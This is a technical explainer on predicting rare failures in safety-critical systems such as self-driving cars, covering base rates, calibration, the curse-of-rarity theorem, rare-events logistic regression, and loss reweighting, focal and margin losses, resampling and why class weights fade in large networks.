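# Learning from Rare Failures in Safety-Critical Prediction: Reweighting, Normalising Flows and Calibration in the Tail

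## Rare failures and the three things a model can be asked about them

Rare-failure prediction deals with harmful events that almost never appear in the data: a collision, a near miss between two aircraft, a rare disease. Engineers want a forecast good enough to act on, but nearly all their training records are of cases where nothing went wrong. Liu and Feng (2022) describe this problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. The rarer the event, the less information a typical record contains about it, and the more records a model needs. They wrote about self-driving cars, but they say medical diagnosis and aerospace have the same problem.

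In an invented example, a fleet of cars with cameras records one million driving windows, each about two seconds long, and 100 of them come just before a collision. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the failure occurs, is 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.0001. The imbalance ratio, the number of non-failure examples per failure example, is 999,900 to 100, or 9,999. Fatal crashes in real driving are much rarer. Liu and Feng put human-level driving at roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A car at 30 mph covers a sixtieth of a mile in two seconds, so that rate is about one fatal crash in six billion windows.

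### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

A program that ignores the video and outputs "safe" for every window would be right 999,900 times out of a million, an accuracy of 99.99%, but it would catch no collisions.

Suppose a detector that does look at the video raises an alarm on 95% of the windows that precede a collision and wrongly on 1% of the others. That gives 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Its accuracy is about 99.0%, lower than that of the program that looks at nothing, so accuracy doesn't help us choose between them. Recall and precision are more useful. Recall is the share of failures that trigger an alarm, here 95%. Precision is the share of alarms that precede a failure, here 95 out of 10,094, or about 0.9%.

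Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the detector. Write r for recall, f for the false-alarm rate (the share of non-failures that draw an alarm) and π for the base rate:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

On a test set where half the windows precede a collision, the same detector has a precision of 99%. On the million windows, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,500 for even half of its alarms to be true.

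This matters for reading published results because researchers often build balanced test sets. *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (2025) describes a public collection of 1,500 dashcam videos, made up of 750 of ordinary driving, 400 of collisions and 350 of near-collisions. (A near-collision is a near failure, meaning an event that comes measurably close to a failure without becoming one.) Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2025) show the effect of the mixture in *BADAS*, where they ran an older collision predictor, DSTA, on several public datasets. Its average precision, which averages precision over the possible alarm thresholds, was 0.06 on a dataset called DAD, which has only 13 collisions that involve the filming car, and 0.92 on DoTA, where 327 of 367 clips are collisions. They also reported the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score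 than a randomly chosen non-failure, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The AUC was 0.59 on DAD and 0.55 on DoTA, so DSTA was close to guessing on both datasets, and slightly closer on DoTA despite its much higher average precision there.

The 1% false-alarm rate in the example is, if anything, optimistic. *Beyond the Beep* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 4.6% for BADAS-2.0, a later model in the same series, on a test of 1,344 clips, down from 10.9% for its predecessor. At 4.6%, the million windows would produce about 46,000 false alarms. That is only a rough guide, since one window from a selected clip is not a random moment of driving, and a higher alarm threshold would cut false alarms but reduce recall somewhat.

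A simulated case in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the example's imbalance. The paper describes a failure predictor for a computer-controlled lunar lander, trained on data with an imbalance ratio of 12,600. The final model correctly identified 99.18% of the failures and 99.06% of the non-failures. The paper's stated aim is high precision and high recall, and its method beats the older ones in its comparison. But if cases arrive at the training ratio, the model at this threshold would raise about 118 false alarms for each failure, a precision of roughly 0.8%.

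### What each kind of error costs

Whether 105 false alarms per true one is tolerable depends on what an alarm triggers. A dashboard light does little harm until the driver learns to ignore it, but emergency braking in dense traffic can itself cause a crash. According to Liu and Feng, a self-driving car that forecasts what other road users will do drives too cautiously if it overestimates the chance of dangerous behaviour, and meets unexpected failures if it underestimates that chance.

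Let p be the chance of a failure, M the harm from missing one, and F the harm from acting needlessly, and assume that acting in time prevents the failure. Acting is worthwhile when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, which means when p exceeds F/(F + M). If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, a car should brake whenever p is above about 0.1%. An error of less than half a percentage point can then change what the car does. If the model outputs 0.05% when the true chance is 0.5%, the car fails to brake when it should, and if the model outputs 0.5% when the true chance is 0.05%, the car brakes when it should not.

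Engineers at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group made this trade by hand in the test car that struck and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the company worried that false alarms would cause the car to make extreme manoeuvres. It therefore built in a one-second "action suppression". When the software detected an emergency, it held back the brakes while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over.

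In Tempe the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and the suppression then delayed its response by one second. With 0.2 seconds left, the system sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

The suppression was one of several failures. By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the pedestrian already required harder braking than the design allowed, and the system was not designed to brake just to make a crash less severe. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her, and it listed the company's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Still, the company had reduced false alarms by making the car respond later to real hazards.

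Newer systems can use a risk score directly to choose a car's path. *BADAS-3.0* (Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini, 2026), which is built to plan as well as to warn, generates six candidate paths and ranks them partly by its own collision-risk score. The ranking is trained to prefer the safer path when the scene carries risk and to agree with the human driver otherwise. A score that is too high or too low can therefore lead to a steering error or unnecessary braking.

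### How a model learns a probability

Most of these predictors learn by minimising a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output was. The usual choice for yes-or-no events is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If the model outputs p, the loss is −ln(p) when a failure follows and −ln(1 − p) when none does. For an output of 0.0001, the loss is 0.0001 if the window turns out safe and 9.2 if it precedes a collision. For an output of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 either way. The average loss is lowest when the output matches the actual frequency of failures. For example, if 1 in 100 windows of some kind ends in a collision, the constant output with the lowest average loss over many such windows is 0.01.

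Training is a long series of small corrections. The computer draws a batch of examples, perhaps a few hundred, and averages their losses. It then calculates the gradient, which gives how the average loss would change if each of the model's adjustable numbers (its parameters) moved slightly. It shifts every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then starts again with a new batch. BADAS-2.0 has about 300 million parameters.

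A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 1% of the windows it scores at 1% precede a collision. Calibration alone is not enough, because a program that outputs 0.0001 for each of the million windows is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one window from another. A model's output is also not necessarily a calibrated probability just because it lies between 0 and 1. The mined collection behind BADAS-2.0 was about 88% non-failures, against 99.99% in the example, and a model trained on such a high proportion of failures tends to give scores that are too high for ordinary roads unless someone corrects them.

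### Three questions with three answers

Everything above concerns only the failure probability, the predicted chance that a failure follows from the present state within a stated time. Bai and colleagues call it "criticality" and write it as P(A | X), the probability of the critical event A given the state X.

A failure probability is hard to interpret without a stated time, because the time is part of its definition. When Goldshmidt and colleagues widened the period before a collision that counted as positive from 1.0 to 2.0 seconds, recall rose from 0.896 to 0.964 and precision fell from 0.792 to 0.741.

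Someone designing tests for the car asks instead what failures look like. Answering this takes a distribution over the conditions in which failures happen, such as speeds, gaps, weather and the movements of other road users. Most of these vary continuously, so the chance that a gap is exactly 12.3 metres is zero. A model can still give a probability density, the amount of probability per unit of width around a value. A density of 0.05 per metre near 12 metres means that the gap falls within a given 10-centimetre band there about 0.5% of the time. A condition with a low density is unusual but not necessarily dangerous. For example, an empty road in light snow at four in the morning may be very unusual and quite safe.

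A regulator deciding whether to license the car mostly cares about the overall failure rate, which is the chance of failure averaged over all the conditions in which the system operates.

Elementary probability ties the three together:

failure rate = average, over all conditions, of the failure probability in each

density of a condition among failures = (its density overall × the failure probability there) / failure rate

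Each formula also depends on the overall distribution of conditions, so answering one question does not answer the others. Suppose fog fills 1% of the million windows, and 20 of the 100 collisions happen in it. The failure probability is then 0.2% per foggy window and about 0.008% per clear one. A collision is about 25 times as likely in a foggy window, yet 80% of collisions happen in clear air. If the fleet moves to a coast where fog fills 10% of the windows and nothing else changes, the failure probabilities in fog and in clear air stay the same. But the failure rate rises from 100 to about 273 per million windows, and fog's share of the collisions rises from 20% to about 73%.

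Different methods address the three questions. Classifiers trained on labelled examples, like BADAS and the lunar-lander model, estimate failure probabilities. To find out what failures look like, engineers often start with falsification, a search for any conditions that make the system fail. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, list optimisation, path planning and reinforcement learning as the main tools for it. But a search returns examples, and *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) points out that such searches tend to converge on a single type of failure. Describing the whole distribution of failures requires methods that draw many varied samples from it, or a generative model such as a normalising flow, which uses an invertible function to turn simple random noise into a complex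 distribution whose densities can be computed exactly.

Corso and colleagues point to importance sampling for estimating the failure rate. It draws cases from a distribution that favours failures, then weights each case to undo the bias. The families of methods are also useful to one another. For example, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) treats a good approximation of the distribution over failures as part of estimating how often they happen.

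Solving one of these problems usually doesn't solve the others. Averaging a classifier's outputs over a representative sample of driving gives the failure rate if the classifier is calibrated. But if it outputs just 0.001 too much on each safe window, the average implies about 1,100 collisions in a million windows that contain only 100. A search in simulation that finds fifty crashes identifies fifty ways to crash, but not how often each would happen on the road. A car can't use even an excellent estimate of the failure rate to predict whether it will hit the pedestrian in front of it.

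Inconsistent terminology makes this worse. Corso and colleagues use "failure probability" for the average over all conditions, which is the failure rate as defined here. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) notes that "failure rate" sometimes means the proportion of test runs that ended in failure. If the search is designed to provoke failures, that proportion could be 60% for a system that almost never fails in service.

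## Why ordinary training learns little from rare failures

Training updates a model's parameters one batch at a time, so how much the model can learn from collisions depends first on how many batches contain one. With a base rate of 0.0001 and batches of 256 windows, the chance that a batch contains a collision is 1 − 0.9999^256, or about 2.5%. A full pass through the million windows takes about 3,900 batches, and about 3,800 of them contain no collision.

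Crashes are even rarer on real roads. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* gives the actual crash rate at one roundabout as 1.21 crashes per 10,000 km. A car at 30 km/h takes about 60 two-second windows to cover a kilometre, so roughly one window in 500,000 contains a crash, or one batch in 1,900.

When a collision appears in a batch, its share of the loss depends on how far training has gone. If the model still outputs 0.5 for every window, the collision accounts for 1/256 of the loss. Once the outputs have fallen to about 0.0001, it accounts for more than 99% and determines most of the update. The model then gets about 39 updates from uneventful driving alone before the next collision appears.

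### The curse of rarity as a theorem

Liu and Feng stated this difficulty as a theorem about a single training step and published the fuller version in *Nature Communications* in 2024.

Each training example has its own gradient for a given model parameter. Because the computer draws examples at random, this gradient is a random variable, G. Training uses the batch average to estimate μ, the average of G over all driving. The estimate is right on average, but it varies from batch to batch, and its variance is the variance of G divided by the batch size.

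Liu and Feng then divide the data into critical examples, which carry information about safety, and normal ones. The share of critical examples is ρ. They compare ordinary training with a second estimator that uses only the critical data. It sums G over the critical examples in the batch, counts every normal example as zero, and still divides by the full batch size. Their theorem rests on two assumptions:

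- Normal examples contribute nothing on average: the mean of G, with critical examples counted as zero, is 0.
- The size of the gradient is independent of whether an example is critical, so critical examples account for a share ρ of the mean of G².

Under the first assumption, both estimators have mean μ. Variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean, so the ordinary estimator has variance E[G²] − μ² per example. By the second assumption, the critical-only estimator has variance ρE[G²] − μ², which is at most ρ(E[G²] − μ²) because ρ ≤ 1. The ordinary estimator's variance is therefore at least 1/ρ times that of the critical-only estimator.

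When ρ = 0.0001, an ordinary batch would need 10,000 times as many windows as the critical-only estimator to be equally precise, or 2.56 million instead of 256.

Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, which they define as r = −log₁₀ρ, so r is 4 when ρ is 0.0001. The factor 10^r is exponential in r, but it equals 1/ρ. They expect the ordinary variance to grow at this rate, provided that the critical-only variance does not shrink as fast. Under their second assumption, though, the critical-only variance does shrink that fast, because it can't exceed ρE[G²]. The ordinary variance can therefore stay the same while μ, the quantity being estimated, shrinks in proportion to ρ. The 2022 version of the paper comes closer to this by noting that the ratio of μ² to the variance falls. If failures become ten times rarer, ordinary training needs about 100 times as many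 examples to keep that ratio the same, and the critical-only estimator needs about ten times as many.

The 2022 version also warns that the critical data can't consist of crashes alone. If the aim is to lower a car's crash rate, the data must include near misses, because the gradient depends on what worked as well as on what failed. Some moments in a drive that ends in a crash may not be critical, since nothing dangerous had begun yet.

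### Testing the assumptions on the smallest possible model

Liu and Feng say that the assumptions simplify the analysis and need only hold roughly. Whether they hold even roughly depends on the task.

The simplest model of a probability has a single parameter, an intercept b, and gives every window the same output, p = 1/(1 + e^(−b)). The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for b is p for a safe window and −(1 − p) for a collision. Every safe window therefore pulls the output down a little, and every collision pulls it up hard. Over the million windows the pulls balance when

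999,900 × p = 100 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 0.0001, the base rate. The same balance holds in larger models of this type. As Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2021), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, point out, ordinary logistic regression always produces predictions whose average over the training data equals the observed share of events. (Logistic regression adds to the intercept a weighted sum of features, such as speed or distance.)

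Without the safe windows, every training example is a collision and raises p, so p approaches 1 as training continues. Adding near misses to the critical data prevents this, but p is still too high. With 100 collisions and 900 near misses, p would settle at 10%, which is 1,000 times the base rate.

The theorem's quantities are easy to calculate for this model at an output of 0.5, where training might start, and at the base rate, where training ends.

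| | Output 0.5 | Output 0.0001 | Under the theorem's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe windows' contribution to the average gradient | +0.49995 | +0.0001 | 0 |
| Collisions' contribution to the average gradient | −0.00005 | −0.0001 | all of it |
| Collisions' share of the mean squared gradient | 0.01% | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| Ordinary variance divided by critical-only variance | 4 | 1.0002 | at least 10,000 |

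At the start of training, the gradient's size is independent of criticality, as Liu and Feng expect of a model with randomly initialised parameters. But nearly all of the average gradient comes from the safe windows, and the critical-only estimator would push the output in the wrong direction. At the end of training, neither assumption holds, and leaving out the safe windows would reduce the variance by only about 0.02%.

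The failure at the end of training extends beyond this tiny model. Training settles where the average gradient is zero, so the contributions of normal and critical data must cancel there. This rules out even the looser condition that Liu and Feng say is enough in practice, that normal data contribute much less than critical data.

Suppose the model also has a feature to use, so it can learn more than the base rate. The feature, such as how hard the car ahead is braking, is scaled to average 0 in safe windows and 1 before collisions, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. If the feature's weight starts at zero and all outputs start at 0.5, safe windows contribute nothing on average to the gradient for that weight, so the first assumption holds exactly. But they add so much noise that the ordinary variance is about 5,000 times the critical-only variance, half the ratio the theorem gives. Once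 the intercept has lowered the outputs to 0.0001, each safe window's gradient is about 5,000 times smaller than before, and the two variances are almost equal.

So for predicting a probability, the theorem seems to describe an early stage of training, when the model still gives ordinary windows high scores. A large network may stay in something like that stage for longer on safe windows that look dangerous. This is a guess from a toy calculation, and the size of the effect in a model such as BADAS-2.0 would have to be measured.

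The first assumption is much more plausible in the task for which Liu and Feng developed their method, which was training simulated background cars to manoeuvre aggressively around a self-driving car in order to test it. The background cars learn nothing about causing a conflict when the cars are far apart, so training can skip those stretches of road. University of Michigan Engineering (2023) reported that cars trained this way sped up testing by thousands of times. The same group has since applied the idea to the self-driving car's own behaviour. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self driving cars near miss driving data can expedite AV algorithm training* (2026) reports a 90% improvement in safety performance from simulation data that better combines near misses with failures. In both cases the model learned how to act, so neither result implies that a collision probability learned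 from critical data alone would be correct.

### What unlimited data would fix

Cross-entropy is not itself biased against rare events. With unlimited data and a rich enough model, ordinary training would learn the right probability for every kind of window, however rare. In the earlier example, fog fills 1% of the windows, and 0.2% of the foggy windows precede a collision, against 0.008% of the clear ones. If the model can tell fog from clear air, its average loss is lowest when it outputs exactly those two probabilities. This would still be true if fog filled only one window in a million, because the model could set its output for fog without changing its output for clear air.

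A fleet with 100 recorded collisions has very limited data. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, studied this problem for political scientists trying to predict wars. Their data contained 303,814 records, one for each pair of countries in each year, and the pair was at war in 1,042 of them. They argue that logistic regression on such data can sharply underestimate the probability of the rare event.

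Suppose a risk score separates events from non-events imperfectly, and the data contain thousands of non-events and five events. The data then show clearly how high a non-event can score but give very little information about how low an event can score. The lowest score among the five events is almost certainly higher than the lowest an event could have. A boundary drawn between the two groups will therefore be too high, and the model will give too low a probability to cases just below it.

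For a model with one feature whose weight is known, King and Zeng give a rough formula for the bias in the intercept, where n is the number of records and π the base rate:

bias ≈ (π − 0.5) / (nπ(1 − π))

When π is small, the bias is about −1 divided by twice the number of events. With 100 collisions it is −0.005, which makes the predicted odds about 0.5% too low. With five collisions, the predicted odds are about 10% too low. The bias approaches zero as events accumulate, regardless of the number of safe windows.

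More complicated cases can be worse. King and Zeng simulated datasets of 20,000 records in which about 30 (0.15%) were events. The probabilities predicted by ordinary logistic regression and by their corrected method differed by an average of 1.8 percentage points at the feature value where the two disagreed most. That is a big gap for an event with a base rate of 0.15%, though it doesn't show how far either method was from the true probability.

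King and Zeng's claim about underestimation needs a qualification, which they partly supply. The predictions must still average out to the observed rate, so an intercept that is too low tends to come with a feature weight that is too high. Their preferred method also adds a correction to each predicted probability. They note that subtracting it would remove the bias, but they add it because that reduces the typical squared error. Puhr and colleagues show that Firth's method, a standard way to remove the small-sample bias in the weights, pulls predictions towards 50%, and that King and Zeng's preferred correction doubles the resulting error in the average prediction. In one small example, with six events among 105 people, Firth's method alone raises the average prediction from the correct 5.71% to 6.38%. For someone who needs calibrated probabilities, correcting the small-sample bias can do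 more harm than leaving it.

### Why more safe driving adds so little

Having few events also limits how precisely anyone can estimate the model. The variance of an estimate is ordinarily inversely proportional to the number of records. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) shows that when events are rare, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of events instead. The theorem applies to datasets that grow while the base rate drops towards zero, slowly enough that the number of events still increases, and it assumes that the effect of each feature stays the same. For example, phoning while driving may make an accident more likely, even though an accident remains unlikely.

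He checked the theorem on simulated data with one feature, whose true weight was 1.

| Records | Events, on average | Mean squared error of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 0.027 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 160 | 0.0067 |

From the first row to the last, the number of records grows by a factor of 1,000 and the number of events by a factor of eight, while the error falls by a factor of nine.

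King and Zeng explain that in logistic regression, a window adds information about the model's weights in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is its predicted probability of a collision (the feature values matter too). This factor is about 0.0001 for a window with p = 0.0001 and 0.16 for one with p = 0.2, about 1,600 times as large. Nearly all safe windows have very low predicted probabilities, and a model with any skill gives higher ones to a disproportionate share of the collisions.

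Most of the safe windows can therefore be discarded, although a probability model still needs some of them. Wang proves that a dataset can lose most of its non-events without reducing precision, as long as the rest still far outnumber the events and a correction accounts for the missing ones. In a simulation with 100,000 records and about 400 events, keeping a little over a tenth of the non-events gave almost the same precision as keeping all of them, but cutting them to roughly the number of events reduced precision significantly. Repeating the events doesn't help, since copies add no information. In Wang's analysis, copying each event a random number of times makes the estimates up to 25% more variable.

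This also limits how much it would help to remove the gradient noise that Liu and Feng describe. Their theorem is about noise in each training step, which larger batches or more passes through the same data can average away, whereas Wang's is about the best fit the data allow once training has finished. Even without gradient noise, the million windows would still contain only 100 collisions to learn from.

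Wang proved his result only for logistic regression, assuming the model has the right form, and conjectures that it extends to other models. Other statisticians have adopted his set-up, including in *Distributed Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2023), which calls the case for it convincing. A neural network with hundreds of millions of parameters may behave differently. It may learn much of what it needs about roads and vehicles from the safe windows, and need the collisions only for the last step, judging how dangerous a recognised scene is.

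Liu and Feng note that the shortage of failure data gets worse as cars become safer. If a fleet halves its collision rate, Wang's result implies that it must drive twice as far to measure the effect of braking distance as precisely as before.

### What unlimited data would not fix

More data won't teach a model a distinction it can't represent. Suppose 10,000 windows show a parked van with nothing behind it, and none ends in a collision. Another ten show a child half visible behind the van, and five of them end in a collision. A model that can tell the two scenes apart should output about 0% for the first and 50% for the second. A model that can't must give both the same output, and its best estimate is 5 in 10,010, or 0.05%. That is below the braking threshold of about 0.1% derived earlier, so the car would not brake for the child.

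Distinguishing the two scenes barely lowers the average loss. Merging them adds about 36 to the total loss over the million windows, or 0.000036 per window. A change that improved every window by 0.00004 would lower the loss more than separating the scenes would, even if it only made the model slightly more confident that empty roads are safe. A network of limited size, or one that stops training early, will tend to learn that change instead, partly because networks usually learn frequent patterns first.

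The loss also does not depend on how severe a collision is. If a model assigns a probability of 0.0001 to a collision and one happens, the loss is 9.2 whether the car scrapes a bumper or kills a pedestrian.

The loss also doesn't depend on what the car does with the prediction. If the true chance of a collision is 50% and the model outputs 40%, the error adds about 0.020 to the average loss for such scenes but doesn't change what the car does, because it brakes at either figure. If the true chance is 0.5% and the model outputs 0.05%, the error adds only about 0.007, but it keeps the car from braking.

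## Weighting, resampling and filtering the training data

The most direct way to make such errors matter in training is to multiply the loss of some examples by a weight. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, write the weighted loss over n examples as

weighted loss = (1/n) × sum over all examples of (w × loss)

where w is larger for the rarer class. The usual choice makes w inversely proportional to the class's share of the data. In the million windows, a collision then counts 9,999 times as much as a safe window, and the two classes have equal total weight.

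With unlimited data, training with inverse-frequency weights maximises balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of non-failures that trigger no alarm. A program that outputs "safe" for every window has a balanced accuracy of 50%, and the detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate has 97%. But balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the base rate, so it doesn't reflect that detector's precision of 0.9%.

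If the true chance of a collision in some kind of window is p, the output with the lowest weighted cross-entropy is

output = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

The output is no longer the probability of a collision, and a later section covers how to convert it back. It passes 0.5 when p exceeds 1/(1 + w). For w = 9,999, this cut-off is 0.01%, the base rate. Some engineers instead use the square root of the inverse frequency, which Zhao and Thrampoulidis describe as a robust choice in earlier experiments. This lowers the relative weight to about 100 and raises the cut-off to about 1%.

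Neither cut-off matches the braking threshold of about 0.1% derived earlier for a collision 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. A weight of 1,000 gives that threshold. In general, the weight that gives the right cut-off is M/F, the harm of a missed failure divided by the harm of a needless action, whatever the imbalance ratio.

Weighting also doesn't change which examples are in each batch, so most batches still contain no collision. If a batch contains one collision and the model outputs 0.5 for every example, that collision, with its weight of 9,999, accounts for about 97.5% of the batch's loss.

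### Focal loss, score offsets and margins

Other methods change the shape of the loss. They are easiest to compare using the logit, or score, s = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted failure probability. The margin m is s for a failure and −s for a non-failure, so it is positive when the score has the correct sign. The cross-entropy loss of an example is then ln(1 + e^(−m)).

| Method | Loss of one example | Setting for the million windows |
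|---|---|---|
| Class weights | w ln(1 + e^(−m)) | w is 9,999 or 100 times as large for a collision |
| Focal loss | (1 − q)^g ln(1 + e^(−m)), where q is the probability given to what happened | With g = 2, a safe window with an output of 10% keeps 1/100 of its loss |
| Logit-adjusted loss | ln(1 + e^(−(m − Δ))) | Δ is +9.2 for a collision and −9.2 for a safe window |
| Label-distribution-aware margin loss (LDAM) | ln(1 + e^(−(m − Δ))), with Δ proportional to 1/N^(1/4) for a class of N examples | Δ is 10 times as large for a collision |
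| Margin adjustment | ln(1 + e^(−m/δ)), with δ proportional to 1/N^k | With k = 0.5, δ is 100 times as large for a collision |

Focal loss weights each example by how well the model already predicts it, regardless of class. It shrinks the loss of easy examples, and nearly all safe windows soon become easy. It also shifts the output that minimises the loss away from the true probability. With g = 2, a model that gives every window the same output has the lowest focal loss at about 3.4%, over 300 times the base rate.

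The 9.2 in the logit-adjusted loss is the natural logarithm of the imbalance ratio. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor and Carmon, 2025) states that, with unlimited data, this loss minimises the average error over the two classes. A simpler version of logit adjustment trains with ordinary cross-entropy and adds 9.2 to every score afterwards. For a yes-or-no predictor, this leaves the ranking of windows unchanged and has the same effect as lowering the alarm threshold from 50% to 0.01%.

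LDAM and margin adjustment push the decision boundary away from the rare class, so that an unseen failure slightly different from the recorded ones still falls on the correct side. Mor and Carmon compared several of these losses in an idealised model with far more dimensions than examples. Logit adjustment did at least as well as margin adjustment when every class was equally easy to recognise, but margin adjustment could do better when the rare classes were easier to recognise than the common ones. A related loss, class-dependent temperature, divides each class's score by a class-specific constant. With only two classes, these constants don't affect the boundary that training eventually reaches, so the method is poorly suited to binary failure prediction.

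### Weights for severity and for the worst cases

Weights can also differ between failures. If each collision's weight is its harm divided by the harm of a needless stop, the output passes 0.5 exactly when the expected harm of continuing exceeds the expected harm of stopping. These weights include severity in the loss, but they make the scarcity of failures worse. If one of the 100 collisions is fatal and counts 100 times as much as each of the others, its window has about half of the total weight on failures.

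Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, avoids setting weights by hand. It is the average loss over the worst share α of the examples:

CVaR = the minimum over t of [t + (1/α) × average of max(loss − t, 0)]

The best t is the loss that only a share α of the examples exceed. If α = 1% and a model gives every window the same low output, the worst 10,000 losses come from the 100 collisions and 9,900 safe windows. The best constant output is therefore 1%, or 100 times the base rate.

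CVaR is one case of distributionally robust training, which minimises the highest average loss over a set of possible data distributions. For CVaR, the set contains every reweighting of the data that gives no example more than 1/α times its normal weight. Another version divides the data into groups, such as clear days and foggy nights, and minimises the average loss of the worst-performing group. This protects small groups whose errors would barely affect the overall average. CVaR is particularly vulnerable to label errors, because a mislabelled window can have one of the highest losses, and training then concentrates on it.

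### Repeating, dropping and inventing examples

Oversampling repeats failures during training. If half of every batch of 256 consists of collisions, each of the 100 collisions appears about 10,000 times during one pass through the safe windows. On average, the updates point in the same direction as with inverse-frequency weights, so oversampling also optimises for balanced accuracy. Unlike weighting, it ensures that every batch contains collisions, but a large network can memorise 100 clips repeated so often.

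Undersampling drops non-failures. Cutting the safe windows to 100 also balances the classes, but it discards 99.99% of the safe driving. For logistic regression, cutting that far reduces precision, as the previous section explained.

SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) makes new failures from old ones. It picks a failure x₁, picks another failure x₂ from among its nearest neighbours, and creates

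x = x₁ + λ(x₂ − x₁)

with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1. It aims at the same balance as oversampling, with some variety among the added failures. The method assumes that whatever lies between two failures is also a failure. That is plausible for two rear-end collisions at slightly different speeds. It is false for one car that swerves left into a barrier and another that swerves right, because the midpoint drives straight on.

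### Why weights fade in large networks

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) tested whether class weights change what a neural network finally learns. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small CIFAR-10 photographs of each and making 1,000 passes through the data. The weights ranged from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs.

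Early in training, the heavily weighted class received more of the predictions, as it should. The effect then faded, and for most weights the final networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, and 78% of models that differed only in their random starting values agreed. (The two figures aren't quite comparable, because each of the 17 was a majority vote of nine runs.)

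Byrd and Lipton also saw the effect of weighting fade when they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases. The effect of extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, but engineers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. In another test, Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class and weighted the loss to compensate. Removing the examples clearly changed the balance of the predictions, and the weights did not restore it.

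The reason is that a large network can classify every training example correctly. Training can then keep lowering the loss just by scaling up all the scores. Consider one feature that measures danger, with the most dangerous-looking safe window at 0 and the least dangerous-looking collision at 1. The score is c × (feature − b), where b is the boundary and c is the scale. For a given large c, the cross-entropy on these two windows is lowest at about

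b = 0.5 − ln(w) / 2c

Without weights, the boundary lies halfway. With w = 9,999, it lies at 0.27 when c is 20, at 0.45 when c is 100, and at 0.495 when c is 1,000. A weight of 9,999 is equivalent to shifting the score by 9.2, which matters less as the scores grow. The same is true of the offsets in LDAM and the logit-adjusted loss. According to Mor and Carmon, focal loss also ends at the same boundary as cross-entropy.

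SMOTE doesn't help in this situation if the boundary is a straight line or plane. Each synthetic failure lies between two real ones, so it is never closer to the boundary than the nearer of the two and can't move the boundary.

In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved that if a straight boundary can separate the training data, gradient descent on a linear model with any bounded weights converges to the boundary with the largest margin. Their upper bound on the remaining distance to that boundary shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t after t steps, so halving the bound reached at 1,000 steps means training for a million. Training converges faster if the weights are larger for examples close to the boundary. For neural networks, they showed that the best margin is the same for any bounded weights once the penalty on large parameters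 becomes very small.

The theorem also explains why weighting sometimes has a lasting effect. If the classes overlap too much for the model to separate them, as is usual for a small logistic regression on rare events, the weights help determine the final boundary. A strong penalty on large parameters (L2 regularisation) stops the scores from growing, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the effect of weighting. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not stop that growth and did not restore the effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, restored part of the effect in one type of network, though they could not say why.

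Weighting probably has little effect on a failure predictor, even though the same traffic scene sometimes ends in a collision and sometimes doesn't. No two recorded clips are identical, so a network with hundreds of millions of parameters can probably still fit every label. Byrd and Lipton tested a version of this by flipping the labels of 5% of the training images. The classes then overlapped in principle, but the network could still fit all the training data, and the weights again had little effect.

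### Losses that keep the effect of weights

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced the problem to the shape of the loss. (This Wang is not the author of the rare-events theorem in the previous section.) Cross-entropy falls exponentially as the margin grows, and they replaced that part of the curve with a slower decline:

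loss = 1 / (m − (β − 1))^a when m ≥ β

With a = 1 and β = 1, this is 1/m. In the one-feature example, once both windows have margins above 1, the weighted loss is lowest at b = 1/(1 + √w). This boundary does not depend on the scale c, and for w = 9,999 it lies at about 0.01. Margin adjustment also has a lasting effect, because it fixes the ratio of the two distances to the boundary.

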